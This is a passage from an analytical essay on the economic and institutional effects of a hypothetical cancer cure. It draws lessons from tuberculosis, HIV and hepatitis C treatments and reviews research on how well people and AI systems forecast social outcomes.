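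Losing even $300 billion a year in cancer spending would not wreck the economy. American health spending grew by 7.2% in 2024, or about $355 billion, which is more than the estimated cost of treating tumours. Some of that growth came from higher prices, but it suggests that within a few years the rest of the health system could employ most of the people who now treat cancer. Insurers could use their savings to lower premiums or pay for other care, and patients would keep most of the $16.2 billion that the National Cancer Institute (2021) estimates they spent out of pocket on cancer care in 2019.

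The other reply is that workers can change jobs and buildings can serve new purposes. The surgeon says that he could return to general surgery after some retraining, and that his laboratory skills would be useful in studying other diseases. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, makes the same point about hospitals, citing those that once treated only tuberculosis. He adds that the disruption would be gradual, because researchers would need years or even decades to establish how well a cure worked against every type of cancer. This point about timing is a good argument about a real cure, but it doesn't apply to the test case, in which deaths stop at once.

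The surgeon also expects Medicare spending to fall, which is doubtful, because Goldman and colleagues found that eliminating a single disease would save the programme little. Still, both writers are arguing against the conspiracy theory that doctors and drug companies would hide a cure to protect their incomes, so they only need to show that the country would cope, and they do. The surgeon accepts that a cure could cause "major disruptions" in health care, and recalls that heart surgeons lost a lot of business when cardiologists learned to treat blocked arteries without open surgery.

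It is hard to tell from national totals how badly particular places would suffer, because the totals are the same whether cancer work is spread across many hospitals or concentrated in one. Suppose ten hospitals like the invented one each have revenue of 1,000 and a surplus of 30, and cancer brings in 670 of their combined 10,000. If they share the cancer work equally, each loses revenue of 67. With the same proportion of avoidable costs as before, each hospital's surplus falls by about 18, to 12, and none of them is in danger. If one specialist hospital does all the cancer work, it has a deficit of about 149 and the other nine lose nothing.

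Poupard's prediction about research centres is therefore more plausible than the one about the country. A nurse in a large city can move from a cancer ward to a heart ward across the street. In a town where the cancer centre is the main employer, she may have to sell her house when many of her colleagues are selling theirs. Merck has about 30,000 employees in the United States, and not all of those who work on cancer would find similar jobs near home. The savings would reach millions of people in small amounts through lower bills and premiums, and few of them would notice.

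### What managers, insurers and legislators do next

With good accounts, a superintelligence could calculate in 2029 how much income from cancer treatment each hospital and drug company stood to lose. It would still have to predict how people would respond. Merck's managers could buy more companies, cut research or sell the business. Insurers could pass on their savings or keep them, and Congress could replace lost 340B income with direct payments to rural hospitals.

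Any of three changes would close the invented hospital's deficit of 10. Insurers could pay 1.2% more for all its remaining work, the county could raise a small local tax, or the managers could close a transfusion service that brings in 5 and costs 15, and send its patients to the next town. Only closing the service would mean a two-hour drive for the man with the blood disease. To predict which change happens, a forecaster would need to know how the insurers bargain, whether local voters would accept the tax, and how much the managers want to keep the service.

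## What followed effective treatments for tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C

Hospital managers, insurers and legislators have had to adapt to sudden medical progress before. Effective drugs arrived for tuberculosis in the 1940s, for HIV in 1996 and for hepatitis C in 2013. Each time, hospitals, companies or investors already depended on the disease. Enough records survive to compare what these groups expected with what happened.

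### Tuberculosis

Before the 1940s, doctors could offer people with tuberculosis of the lungs little beyond rest, good food, fresh air and operations to collapse a diseased lung. Patients spent months or years in special hospitals called sanatoria. In 1943, researchers at Rutgers University discovered streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against the disease. In a British trial published in 1948, 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest.

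In the British trial, many patients improved for a few months on streptomycin and then relapsed, because their bacteria had become resistant to the drug. Within five years, more than half of the patients who took streptomycin had died. Hopes still stayed high for decades. Selman Waksman, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering streptomycin, wrote in 1964 that the complete eradication of tuberculosis was in sight.

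About one tuberculosis bacterium in 100 million resists streptomycin by chance, and a cavity in a diseased lung can hold a billion bacteria, so about ten survive the drug and multiply. If one in 100 million also resists a second drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 10^16 resists both. A patient is very unlikely to carry such a bacterium, so combining the drugs can prevent resistance. Doctors were combining drugs by about 1950, and after isoniazid arrived in 1952, combinations cured nearly everyone who completed the long treatment. Doctors had reason to expect resistance, since Alexander Fleming had warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would cause it. They found a remedy within a few years, partly because the trial had tested patients' bacteria.

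The sanatoria emptied once patients could take pills at home. The Trudeau Sanatorium in Saranac Lake, New York, perhaps the best known in America, closed in 1954 after about 70 years. Waverly Hills in Louisville, Kentucky, closed in 1961 and reopened as a nursing home. National Jewish Hospital in Denver turned to asthma and other lung diseases, and many chest surgeons took up heart and lung cancer surgery. These changes support Steven Novella's argument on Science-Based Medicine that medicine finds new uses for its buildings and skills. By 1952, a forecaster could have known that sanatoria would lose patients, but not that Trudeau would close seven years before Waverly Hills.

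The worst surprise came 30 years later, when tuberculosis cases in the United States began to rise again. They had fallen from about 84,000 in 1953 to 22,000 in 1985, but reached nearly 27,000 in 1992. As the disease became rarer, governments had cut the programmes that controlled it. In the early 1970s, the federal government stopped giving states money reserved for tuberculosis. In 1968, a task force had recommended that New York City close hospital beds for tuberculosis and spend the savings on treating patients in clinics and at home. The city closed the beds but never built up the other services. Of 178 patients whom Harlem Hospital sent home on treatment in 1988, 89% did not complete it. By 1991, about one in five of the city's tuberculosis patients had bacteria resistant to both of the main drugs. Bringing the epidemic under control cost more than $1 billion.

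A forecaster in 1968 could have predicted much of this, including the return of the disease. The task force had asked for the missing services, and doctors already knew that patients who took their drugs irregularly would breed resistant bacteria. But nobody could have predicted HIV, which made the epidemic much larger by weakening the body's defences against tuberculosis.

Cancer does not spread from person to person, so it could not come back in the same way. But new tumours would keep appearing after 2030, and people would still need clinics to find them and supply the drug. If nobody had died of cancer for 20 years, a legislature looking for savings might well cut those clinics.

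### HIV

In 1996, doctors began treating HIV with three drugs at once, for much the same reason they had combined drugs against tuberculosis. The treatment controls HIV but does not cure it, because the virus survives in dormant cells and usually returns within weeks if a patient stops taking the drugs.

In 1997, the mathematician Alan Perelson, the virologist David Ho and their colleagues measured how fast HIV-infected cells disappeared during treatment. They calculated that two to three years of fully effective treatment might clear the virus, unless it also persisted somewhere they had not detected. The calculation was reasonable for the cells they could measure, but it left out dormant immune cells, where other researchers soon showed that HIV could persist. Researchers later estimated that these cells would take more than 60 years to die out.

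Others expected less from HIV treatment. AZT, the first HIV drug, had raised hopes in 1987, but results from a large European trial showed in 1993 that people who started it early did not live longer. When doctors announced the results of combination therapy at a conference in Vancouver in July 1996, AIDS activists warned that its long-term benefits were unproven, according to the Roanoke Times. The benefits turned out to be large, and American deaths from HIV fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to fewer than 17,000 in 1997.

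Many patients had arranged their finances for an early death. They had left their jobs, run up debts, or sold their life insurance through viatical settlements, in which the buyer pays a dying person part of the policy's value in cash and collects the full amount when the person dies. Sellers got more if they had less time left, as the Los Angeles Times' *Servicing Terminally Ill* explained in September 1996. California required buyers to pay at least 80% of the policy's value to someone with six months to live, and 65% to someone with 18 months. *Selling short viatical settlements* estimates that the industry grew from about $5 million in 1989 to $400 million in 1995, and gives projections of more than $500 million for the following years.

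These investments lost value each year the patient survived. The Los Angeles Times (2000) gave the example of an investor who paid $10,000 for the right to $12,000. If the patient died within a year, the investor earned at least 20%. If the patient lived five years, the return fell to 4% a year. After 20 years it would be about 1% a year, and somebody would have had to keep paying the premiums to prevent the policy from lapsing. If the investor had paid them, at $250 a year, he or she would have lost $3,000 over the 20 years.

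The market reacted within months. By July 1996, shares in Dignity Partners, a San Francisco company that bought these policies, had lost 77% of their value, and the company had stopped buying from AIDS patients. Other companies told the Los Angeles Times that the medical news had not surprised them. Most planned to buy policies from people with other incurable diseases, such as cancer, so a cancer cure could have caused the same investors further losses. Some small investors knew much less. Pauline Grissom and her husband put $52,000 into viatical settlements in 1996, buying from a neighbour's nephew who told them that the patients "were all on their deathbeds".

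Buyers could have foreseen this danger, because they were betting against the success of AIDS research. Owning policies on 1,000 patients protected an investor if a few of them lived unusually long, but not if a new drug kept most of them alive. The timing was much harder to predict, because AZT had been so disappointing. Patients who had sold their policies fared better than the buyers, since they kept the money and survived, though their families would receive nothing from the insurance. Many also had to look for work after years away from it.

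Nursing homes built for dying patients lost their purpose too. Rivington House opened in Manhattan in 1995 with 219 beds for people with AIDS, months before the new drugs made most of those beds unnecessary. It closed in 2014, and developers who planned luxury flats later acquired the building. A forecaster in 1996 could have expected such homes to close eventually, but would probably not have guessed that this one would last another 18 years.

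More than half of Americans living with diagnosed HIV are now at least 50. This was foreseeable in 1997, because a 35-year-old patient who survived would be 65 in 2027. The health of these older patients was harder to predict. They have heart disease more often than other people their age, so a demographer who removed HIV deaths from a life table and left every other risk unchanged would have overestimated how long they would live. Some early drugs also changed how the body stores fat, which doctors noticed only after patients had taken them for longer than the original trials lasted. In a large trial reported in 2023, a daily statin reduced serious heart problems in people with HIV by about a third.

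Keeping patients alive also increased the cost of their care. In 1992, medical care for an American with HIV cost an average of $119,000 from infection to death, or roughly $220,000 in 2019 prices. Government economists later estimated the lifetime cost at about $420,000 in the same prices, even after discounting future spending. Most of the money pays for drugs that patients take for the rest of their lives. The test case avoids that expense because its cure is permanent.

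### What people expected of the hepatitis C drugs

Of the three diseases, hepatitis C is the closest comparison to a cure for cancer, because a short course of pills cures it. The virus spreads through blood and attacks the liver. Over decades it can cause severe scarring (cirrhosis), liver failure and cancer. Until 2013, most treatments relied on interferon, whose side effects many patients could not tolerate.

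The new hepatitis C drugs came much sooner than Gilead Sciences, the American company that sold them, had planned. In 2010, Gilead aimed to have a pill against many strains of the virus in 2020, according to *Senate Prints 114-20, Part 1*, the U.S. Senate's report on its investigation into Gilead's prices. A smaller company, Pharmasset, was already testing the drug that Gilead would sell as Sovaldi. In November 2011, Pharmasset announced that it had cured all 40 patients with either of two strains in an early trial.

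Gilead agreed to buy Pharmasset two weeks later for about $11 billion, and Gilead's shares fell 9%. One analyst thought it "remarkable" that a company would give up a third of its value for an unproven drug. Another calculated that Gilead would need hepatitis C sales of $4 billion a year to justify the purchase, which he considered difficult but not impossible. Gilead sold $12.4 billion of the hepatitis C drugs in 2014, their first full year on the market.

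The price was one reason for the difference. Pharmasset had planned to charge $36,000 for a course of treatment, and Gilead's bankers had considered $55,000 to $75,000. Gilead launched Sovaldi at $84,000, and then a simpler and more effective pill, Harvoni, at $94,500 (Los Angeles Times, *Report says Sovaldi drug maker Gilead was focused on profits, not patients*, 2015). Based on Pharmasset's own figures, making the pills would cost about $450 a course. Nobody could have predicted the price from the chemistry or the cost of production, because it depended on what Gilead thought insurers would pay.

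Before the drugs went on sale, doctors knew that a better treatment was coming and advised many patients to wait for it, a practice called warehousing. Gilead estimated in 2013 that only 58,000 Americans were having treatment. If people learned in 2028 that a cancer cure would arrive in 2030, some patients with slow-growing tumours could similarly put off surgery and chemotherapy. The county hospital would then begin to lose income two years before the cure, and some patients might wait too long.

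### Who got the hepatitis C cure

Insurers could have foreseen trouble by multiplying the price by the number of patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 2.4 million American adults had hepatitis C, while the Senate investigators put the number as high as 5.2 million. Treating them all at $84,000 each would have cost between $200 billion and $437 billion. In 2014, Americans spent about $300 billion on all prescription drugs from pharmacies. Even at Pharmasset's planned price, the bill would have been at least $86 billion.

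States responded by rationing Sovaldi. At least 27 state Medicaid programmes restricted it to the sickest patients, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Executive summary* of the investigation. Highleyman's *Many People With Hepatitis C Still Aren’t Getting Treatment* (2026) reports that many also required patients to stop drinking and taking drugs, or to see a liver specialist. In 2014, Medicaid programmes spent more than $1 billion on Sovaldi and treated less than 2.4% of their patients with hepatitis C, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Congressional Study Finds Excessive Profit-Seeking in USD84K Hepatitis Drug Sovaldi* (2015).

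Gilead had foreseen some of this. Its own analysis showed that more patients would get treatment at a lower price, and the company considered how much it could charge without provoking public outrage or a congressional inquiry. But the Senate Finance Committee found that Gilead had underestimated the reaction to the price, the number of people who would be treated, and the cost to insurers.

Some states tried to solve the problem with a subscription, paying a lump sum for as much of the drug as they needed. A state that pays $50 million a year spends $50,000 per person if it treats 1,000 people but $10,000 if it treats 5,000, so it has a reason to find more patients. Louisiana began such a contract in July 2019 and gave the drugs free to people on Medicaid and in prison. Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, estimated that a national programme would save the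 government $13 billion in ten years, according to gutsandgrowth's *Hepatitis C is Undertreated in the U.S* (2023), a post on a doctor's blog.

Washington State also began a hepatitis C elimination programme in July 2019, under a contract for one of the drugs. *Trends in Utilization and Costs Following a Hepatitis C Elimination Initiative* found that the number of treatments had been falling every month, rose briefly when the programme started, and then resumed falling. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted care from 2020, so the programme might have done better in other years. But a cheaper drug helps only if people know they are infected and can get to a doctor.

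Most Americans diagnosed with hepatitis C had still not recovered years later. Wester, Osinubi and colleagues, in *Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade*, analysed a national laboratory company's records from 2013 to 2022 for about a million people with the infection. Only 34% later had a test showing that the virus had gone, compared with a national target of 80% for 2030. Some of the 34% had recovered without treatment, as about a third of newly infected people do. According to *State-Specific Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascades*, the proportion whose virus had gone ranged from 10% in West Virginia to 51% in Connecticut.

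The latest figures are slightly better. Symum, Hoots and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Care Cascade Outcome Measures for Hepatitis C*, followed 51,068 insured adults who tested positive for infection between 2019 and 2021. By mid-2022, 39.9% had tested clear of the virus. Only 35.7% had started treatment within a year, and 26.1% had both started treatment and later tested clear. These figures understate the number cured, because many people weren't retested. But even if everyone who collected at least eight weeks of pills and wasn't retested was cured, only about 47% would be known or presumed free of the virus.

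The drugs worked about as well as they had in trials, clearing the virus in 95% of treated patients who had a follow-up test. But many people didn't get them, and even among patients with commercial insurance, fewer than half started treatment. A forecaster who knew only the trial results in 2013 could therefore have accurately predicted what would happen to a patient who took the drug, but not how many patients would take it.

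Egypt shows how much the outcome depended on government policy. It tested most of its adults for hepatitis C and bought the drugs cheaply. Razavi, Waked and colleagues (2025), in *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023*, estimate that Egypt treated 3.5 million people with the new drugs, 1.6 million of them in a single year. Those 3.5 million were more than a quarter of all people treated worldwide. Globally, only 21% of infections were treated over the ten years.

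New infections also reduced the effect of the cure in the United States. CDC's *2026 Viral Hepatitis National Progress Report* estimates that they rose from 44,700 in 2017 to 77,400 in 2024, though the death rate fell by almost half in that time. Most new infections come from sharing needles. Health officials in Massachusetts had reported a rise in infections among young people by 2011, so a forecaster could have seen the trend before the drugs arrived. How large the rise became depended on how many people would start to inject heroin and fentanyl. Hepatitis C also kept killing people who could have taken the cure. CDC's *Breakthrough Cures for Hepatitis C Still Fail to Reach the Vast Majority* reports that the disease contributed to more than 14,800 deaths in 2020.

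A cancer cure would probably reach a larger share of the people who needed it than hepatitis C drugs have, because most people with cancer eventually feel ill and see a doctor. Hepatitis C can cause no symptoms for years, and many infected people are poor, uninsured or in prison. The test case assumes that everyone in danger gets the drug. In reality, the number of lives saved would be hard to forecast, and every estimate of the cure's effects on pensions and hospitals depends on that number.

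### Is curing patients a sustainable business?

Gilead's hepatitis C sales rose and fell quickly. They reached about $19 billion worldwide in 2015, but in 2018 Goldman Sachs analysts expected less than $4 billion for the year. In an April 10, 2018 report to biotechnology clients, the analysts asked, "Is curing patients a sustainable business model?" ConsumerAffairs' *Goldman Sachs warns biotech clients that curing patients may not be ‘sustainable’* reported that they did not answer directly. WHYY's *Are financial incentives holding back cures?* reported that they acknowledged the tremendous value of one-time cures for patients and society, but warned that such cures could make it hard to maintain a steady income.

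The analysts attributed the fall to the "gradual exhaustion" of the pool of patients, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'Is Curing Patients a Sustainable Business Model?' Goldman Sachs Analysts Ask*. A company that cures an infectious disease loses both the patients it cures and the people they would have infected. But between 2.5 million and 4 million Americans still have hepatitis C, according to *Hepatitis C is curable*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Pharmacies supplied 185,677 courses of treatment in 2015 and 68,523 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, treating 2.5 million people would take 36 years, even if nobody else caught the virus. Meeting the national targets would require about 260,000 courses a year.

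Gilead had run short of patients who were easy to reach and whose insurers would pay. It also had to cut its prices when AbbVie launched a similar drug, giving large insurers and drug plans discounts that industry sources put at around 40%. Even by 2023, the number of people treated in high-income countries had fallen only 41% from its peak, according to Razavi and colleagues, so lower prices and lost customers must explain much of the 80% fall in Gilead's sales. This was foreseeable, since Pharmasset's executives had told their board in 2010 that most large companies making antiviral drugs expected hepatitis C to be the next big market.

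The cure made Gilead's purchase of Pharmasset extremely profitable, as Gilead's sales in 2014 alone exceeded the purchase price. But investors who bought Gilead's shares in 2015 expecting such sales to continue were likely to be disappointed.

Goldman's analysts thought cures for common cancers would be less risky for business because the number of new patients stays stable. Curing one person's bowel cancer does not prevent anyone else's. A company selling a cancer cure would first treat a large backlog of patients, then roughly 2 million newly diagnosed Americans each year. Its sales would fall after the backlog cleared, but not towards zero. Competition could still reduce the price, as it did for hepatitis C.

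### Liver transplants

People expected the hepatitis C drugs to reduce the need for liver transplants, as PBS noted in its report on the Senate investigation, *Maker of $1,000 hepatitis C pill was focused on profits, not patients*. The need did fall in the first years after the drugs arrived, when the rate at which Americans joined the waiting list with liver failure caused by hepatitis C dropped by about a third.

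The total number of liver transplants nevertheless rose, from about 6,500 in 2013 to more than 10,600 in 2023. Far more people needed livers than could get them, so patients with other diseases received the livers that hepatitis C patients no longer needed. Alcohol soon became the most common reason for a transplant. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the cure's effect on hepatitis C and still been wrong to expect less work for transplant surgeons. A cancer cure might leave heart surgeons and intensive care units just as busy if other patients are already waiting for them. The county hospital's ward could stay open for the same reason, if the waiting patients have insurance that pays enough.

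The hepatitis C drugs also increased the supply of organs for transplant. Surgeons had rarely given organs from infected donors to uninfected patients, but now they could transplant the organ and cure the recipient's infection afterwards. In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, ten patients received infected kidneys, and the drugs cleared the virus from all ten. Surgeons later extended the practice to hearts, lungs and livers. Many of the donors were young people who had died of drug overdoses, so the drug epidemic that was spreading hepatitis C also made more organs available.

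A forecaster in 2011 could have predicted this use of infected organs, because it was well known that hospitals were turning them down and that a drug that could clear the virus was in trials. Predicting how many organs would become available would have been much harder, because the number depended on future overdose deaths.

### Which effects people could have foreseen

The table counts an effect as foreseen if people who mattered to the outcome expected it. An effect was foreseeable but neglected if the necessary facts were available, but those people missed it or did too little about it. It was not foreseeable if predicting it required an event, measurement or decision that had not yet happened.

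These judgments are made in hindsight. Warnings that came true are easy to find in the records and seem wiser than the many that did not, but people at the time had no sure way to know which were right. The three diseases are also a poor sample. They are famous partly because their treatments had dramatic consequences, so they can show how forecasts fail but not how often. None of them was as expensive as cancer or killed as many Americans in a year.

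The forecasters were all human, and a superintelligence would probably have done best at predicting the effects that people neglected. It could have multiplied the price of a drug by the number of patients in every state, read the task force's report, and noticed that one discovery could ruin every investor in AIDS patients' life insurance. It would still have needed to persuade somebody to act, and New York's officials followed only half of the good advice they had in 1968. For unforeseeable effects, it might have given a sensible range or proposed an experiment to get the missing measurement, but reasoning longer about the available evidence would not have revealed which heroin users would share needles ten years later.

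| Effect | Judgment | What people knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sanatoria lose their patients | Foreseen | Patients could take the drugs at home |
| Hepatitis C pills cure about 95% of people who take them | Foreseen | Trials had shown similar results |
| Fewer people need new livers because of hepatitis C | Foreseen | The virus was a leading cause of liver failure |
| A high price keeps hepatitis C patients from treatment | Foreseen by Gilead, which underestimated the reaction | Its own analysis linked price to access |
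| Tuberculosis resists a single drug | Foreseeable but neglected | Fleming had warned about penicillin |
| Tuberculosis returns after cuts to control programmes | Foreseeable but neglected | New York's task force had asked for more outpatient care |
| Investors lose money on AIDS patients' life insurance | Foreseeable but neglected | Returns depended on early deaths, and new drugs were in trials |
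| People with HIV grow old and need long-term care | Foreseeable but neglected | Death rates had fallen sharply by 1997 |
| Hepatitis C drugs strain state budgets | Foreseeable but neglected | Estimates of the number of patients existed before the launch |
| Gilead's sales fall quickly | Foreseeable but neglected | Rival companies were developing similar drugs |
| Surgeons use organs infected with hepatitis C | Foreseeable but neglected | Hospitals were turning these organs away |
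| HIV worsens the return of tuberculosis | Not foreseeable | Nobody knew of HIV when the cuts began |
| Dormant HIV survives for decades | Not foreseeable | Nobody had measured how long the dormant cells live |
| Early HIV drugs change how the body stores fat | Not foreseeable | The original trials were too short to show it |
| New hepatitis C infections rise by 73% from 2017 to 2024 | Direction foreseeable, size not | Infections among young people were already rising |
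| Waverly Hills closes in 1961 and Rivington House in 2014 | Not foreseeable | The closures depended on later decisions |

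## Tests of how well people and AI systems forecast social outcomes

To measure how often forecasts fail, researchers have to collect many of them before the outcomes are known and score them all by the same rule. They have done this with teams of scientists, skilled amateurs and, increasingly, AI systems.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual scoring rule for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a county hospital a 70% chance of closing its cancer ward by 2035. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the ward closes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays open. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

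A mediocre average score can mean that the forecaster lacked skill or that the events depended on chance. Suppose 400 of 1,000 hospitals close their wards. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate gives each hospital a 40% chance of closing its ward, and her average squared error is 0.24. A second forecaster reads the hospitals' accounts and works out that half of them have a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance. Her average squared error is 0.15, which is 37.5% lower. Statisticians call this proportional reduction R². It is 0 for a forecaster who does no better than quoting the overall rate and 1 for one who is always exactly right.

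If nothing in the available records could divide the hospitals any further, the 0.15 would be irreducible error, and a superintelligence with the same records would also score 0.15. But we can't tell from the score whether the second forecaster has reached that limit. A third forecaster might do better by interviewing the board members.

### 160 teams and the same families

The Fragile Families Challenge was a large attempt to find out how predictable people's lives are. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report that 160 teams worked with the same data from a study of American children. The data contained nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's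 material hardship, and whether the family would be evicted or the child's main carer would lose a job or take part in job training. The organisers kept some of the answers secret and used them to score the predictions.

The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark that used only four variables did almost as well.

A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without a benchmark. For example, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring accuracy, reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Giving every family a 6% chance of eviction would score about 0.056, much better than the 0.25 from giving every family a 50% chance, but it requires no knowledge of any particular family. A model with an R² of 0.05 would reduce the score only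 to about 0.054.

The organisers, Salganik and colleagues, compared the teams' mistakes to separate a lack of skill from irreducible error. They found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the team's technique. Teams with different techniques tended to fail on the same families, whereas they should have failed on different ones if poor techniques had been the main problem.

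This is good evidence that a better method would have gained little from the same data. It is weaker evidence about what anyone could ever predict, because every team lacked the information the study hadn't recorded, and the models were trained on only a few thousand families. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study to find out where the unpredictability came from. Researchers could in principle have recorded some of what was missing, such as an uncle who helps with homework, but no record from age nine could include a car crash three years later.

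Richer data can improve predictions, since an essay may contain information that a questionnaire doesn't collect. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of people born in Britain in 1958, found that a language model could use essays to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or experts' assessments.

In a test particularly relevant to a cancer cure, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used several machine-learning methods to predict how long individual people would live. The best method explained 1.3% of the variation in lifespan (R² = 0.013). Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, so it barely distinguished people who would die young from people who would live to 95. The models relied on social and demographic data, and medical records would presumably improve the predictions.

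### Estimating a ceiling for online posts

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to estimate the highest accuracy that any forecaster could reach. They treated success as a mixture of skill and luck:

success = f(q) + ε

Here q is the quality of a product or post, f is the rule that turns quality into expected success, and ε is luck. A perfect forecaster would know q and f exactly but could not know ε in advance. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation in success, nobody can achieve an R² above 0.6.

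"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" first used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to test how well information available before a tweet appeared could predict how many times people would retweet it. Content alone gave an R² below 0.05, while basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or to 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Past success alone did almost as well as everything combined, which suggested that collecting more facts of the same kind would add little.

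Martin and colleagues simulated how posts spread through an artificial network of 7 million users, because no one can release the same tweet twice under identical conditions to measure the role of luck. They ran 8 billion cascades, with 1,000 for each combination of starting user and level of infectiousness. Any difference among those 1,000 was luck, because everything else was identical. When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread enormously and sometimes didn't. In one version with equally infectious posts, raising the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

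The simulation can separate skill from luck exactly only because its designers decided what would count as luck. In the artificial network, a random number determines whether a follower passes on a post. On Twitter, that may depend on whether she is awake, what she has just read and her mood, and a better-informed forecaster might know some of this. The real-world figure of 0.48 also came from a method that couldn't read a post the way a language model now can. The exact limits on accuracy therefore apply only to the simulation. The more general finding, that small errors about the starting conditions can ruin a forecast of an individual cascade, is more likely to hold elsewhere.

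Averages were again much easier to predict. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model had an R² of about 0.34 for individual cascades. The R² rose to about 0.98 when its researchers compared average predictions with average outcomes.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that they could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

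ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and concern single events. The others are generated automatically from databases and concern, for example, whether a share price or an economic statistic will rise. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

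AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Its overall result had a p-value of 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that unfavourable to the AI about 41% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove that there is none. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI victory.

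Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem too. The humans and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty, and the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The humans' score on market questions is also based on only 57 questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark. Luck strongly affects results in samples that small. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster who gives the true probabilities loses to one who adds random errors to them in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The institute planned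 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should allow a fairer comparison.

In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that AI might pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants took part, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

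One win doesn't establish that AI is better than the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But he thinks AI is now close to human performance, though a year earlier he wrote that it could not compete. He says much of the improvement comes from how much research an AI can do. In half an hour it can complete work that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, which is harder than reading a county hospital's accounts and staffing records would be.

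The blogger Scott Alexander makes a stronger claim in his essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He says that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind. He bases this on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, so the weaknesses of those tests also apply to his claim.

### Predicting the results of experiments

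Most tournament questions are about what will happen. An experiment measures what an intervention causes, so predicting its result is more like predicting the effects of a cure.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. The experiments had measured 476 treatment effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which equalled or exceeded that of human forecasters. GPT-4's training data might have included some of the published results, so the researchers also tested it on unpublished studies and found that its accuracy remained high.

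A high correlation shows that a forecaster ranks effects well, but not that it gets their sizes right. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The final version of the study, with almost 120,000 participants, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Steve Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology who was not one of its authors, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. *Der berechenbare Mensch*, in the German newspaper taz, reports that people overestimate effects too, and that GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies involving field experiments. A survey experiment can measure what people say minutes after reading a message, while a field experiment measures how they behave in ordinary life, which a forecast about hospitals would have to predict.

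Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, but their system did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on something else, such as a message that persuades young people but not older people. The consequences of a cure depend heavily on interactions. For example, losing cancer patients would close a hospital ward only if the hospital relied on the income from treating them and nobody replaced that income.

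Some researchers have tried to build "digital twins", which are AI models set up to answer as particular people would. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports a study in which such twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. A superintelligence would need much better copies to predict how each member of a hospital board would vote.

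### The strongest test so far

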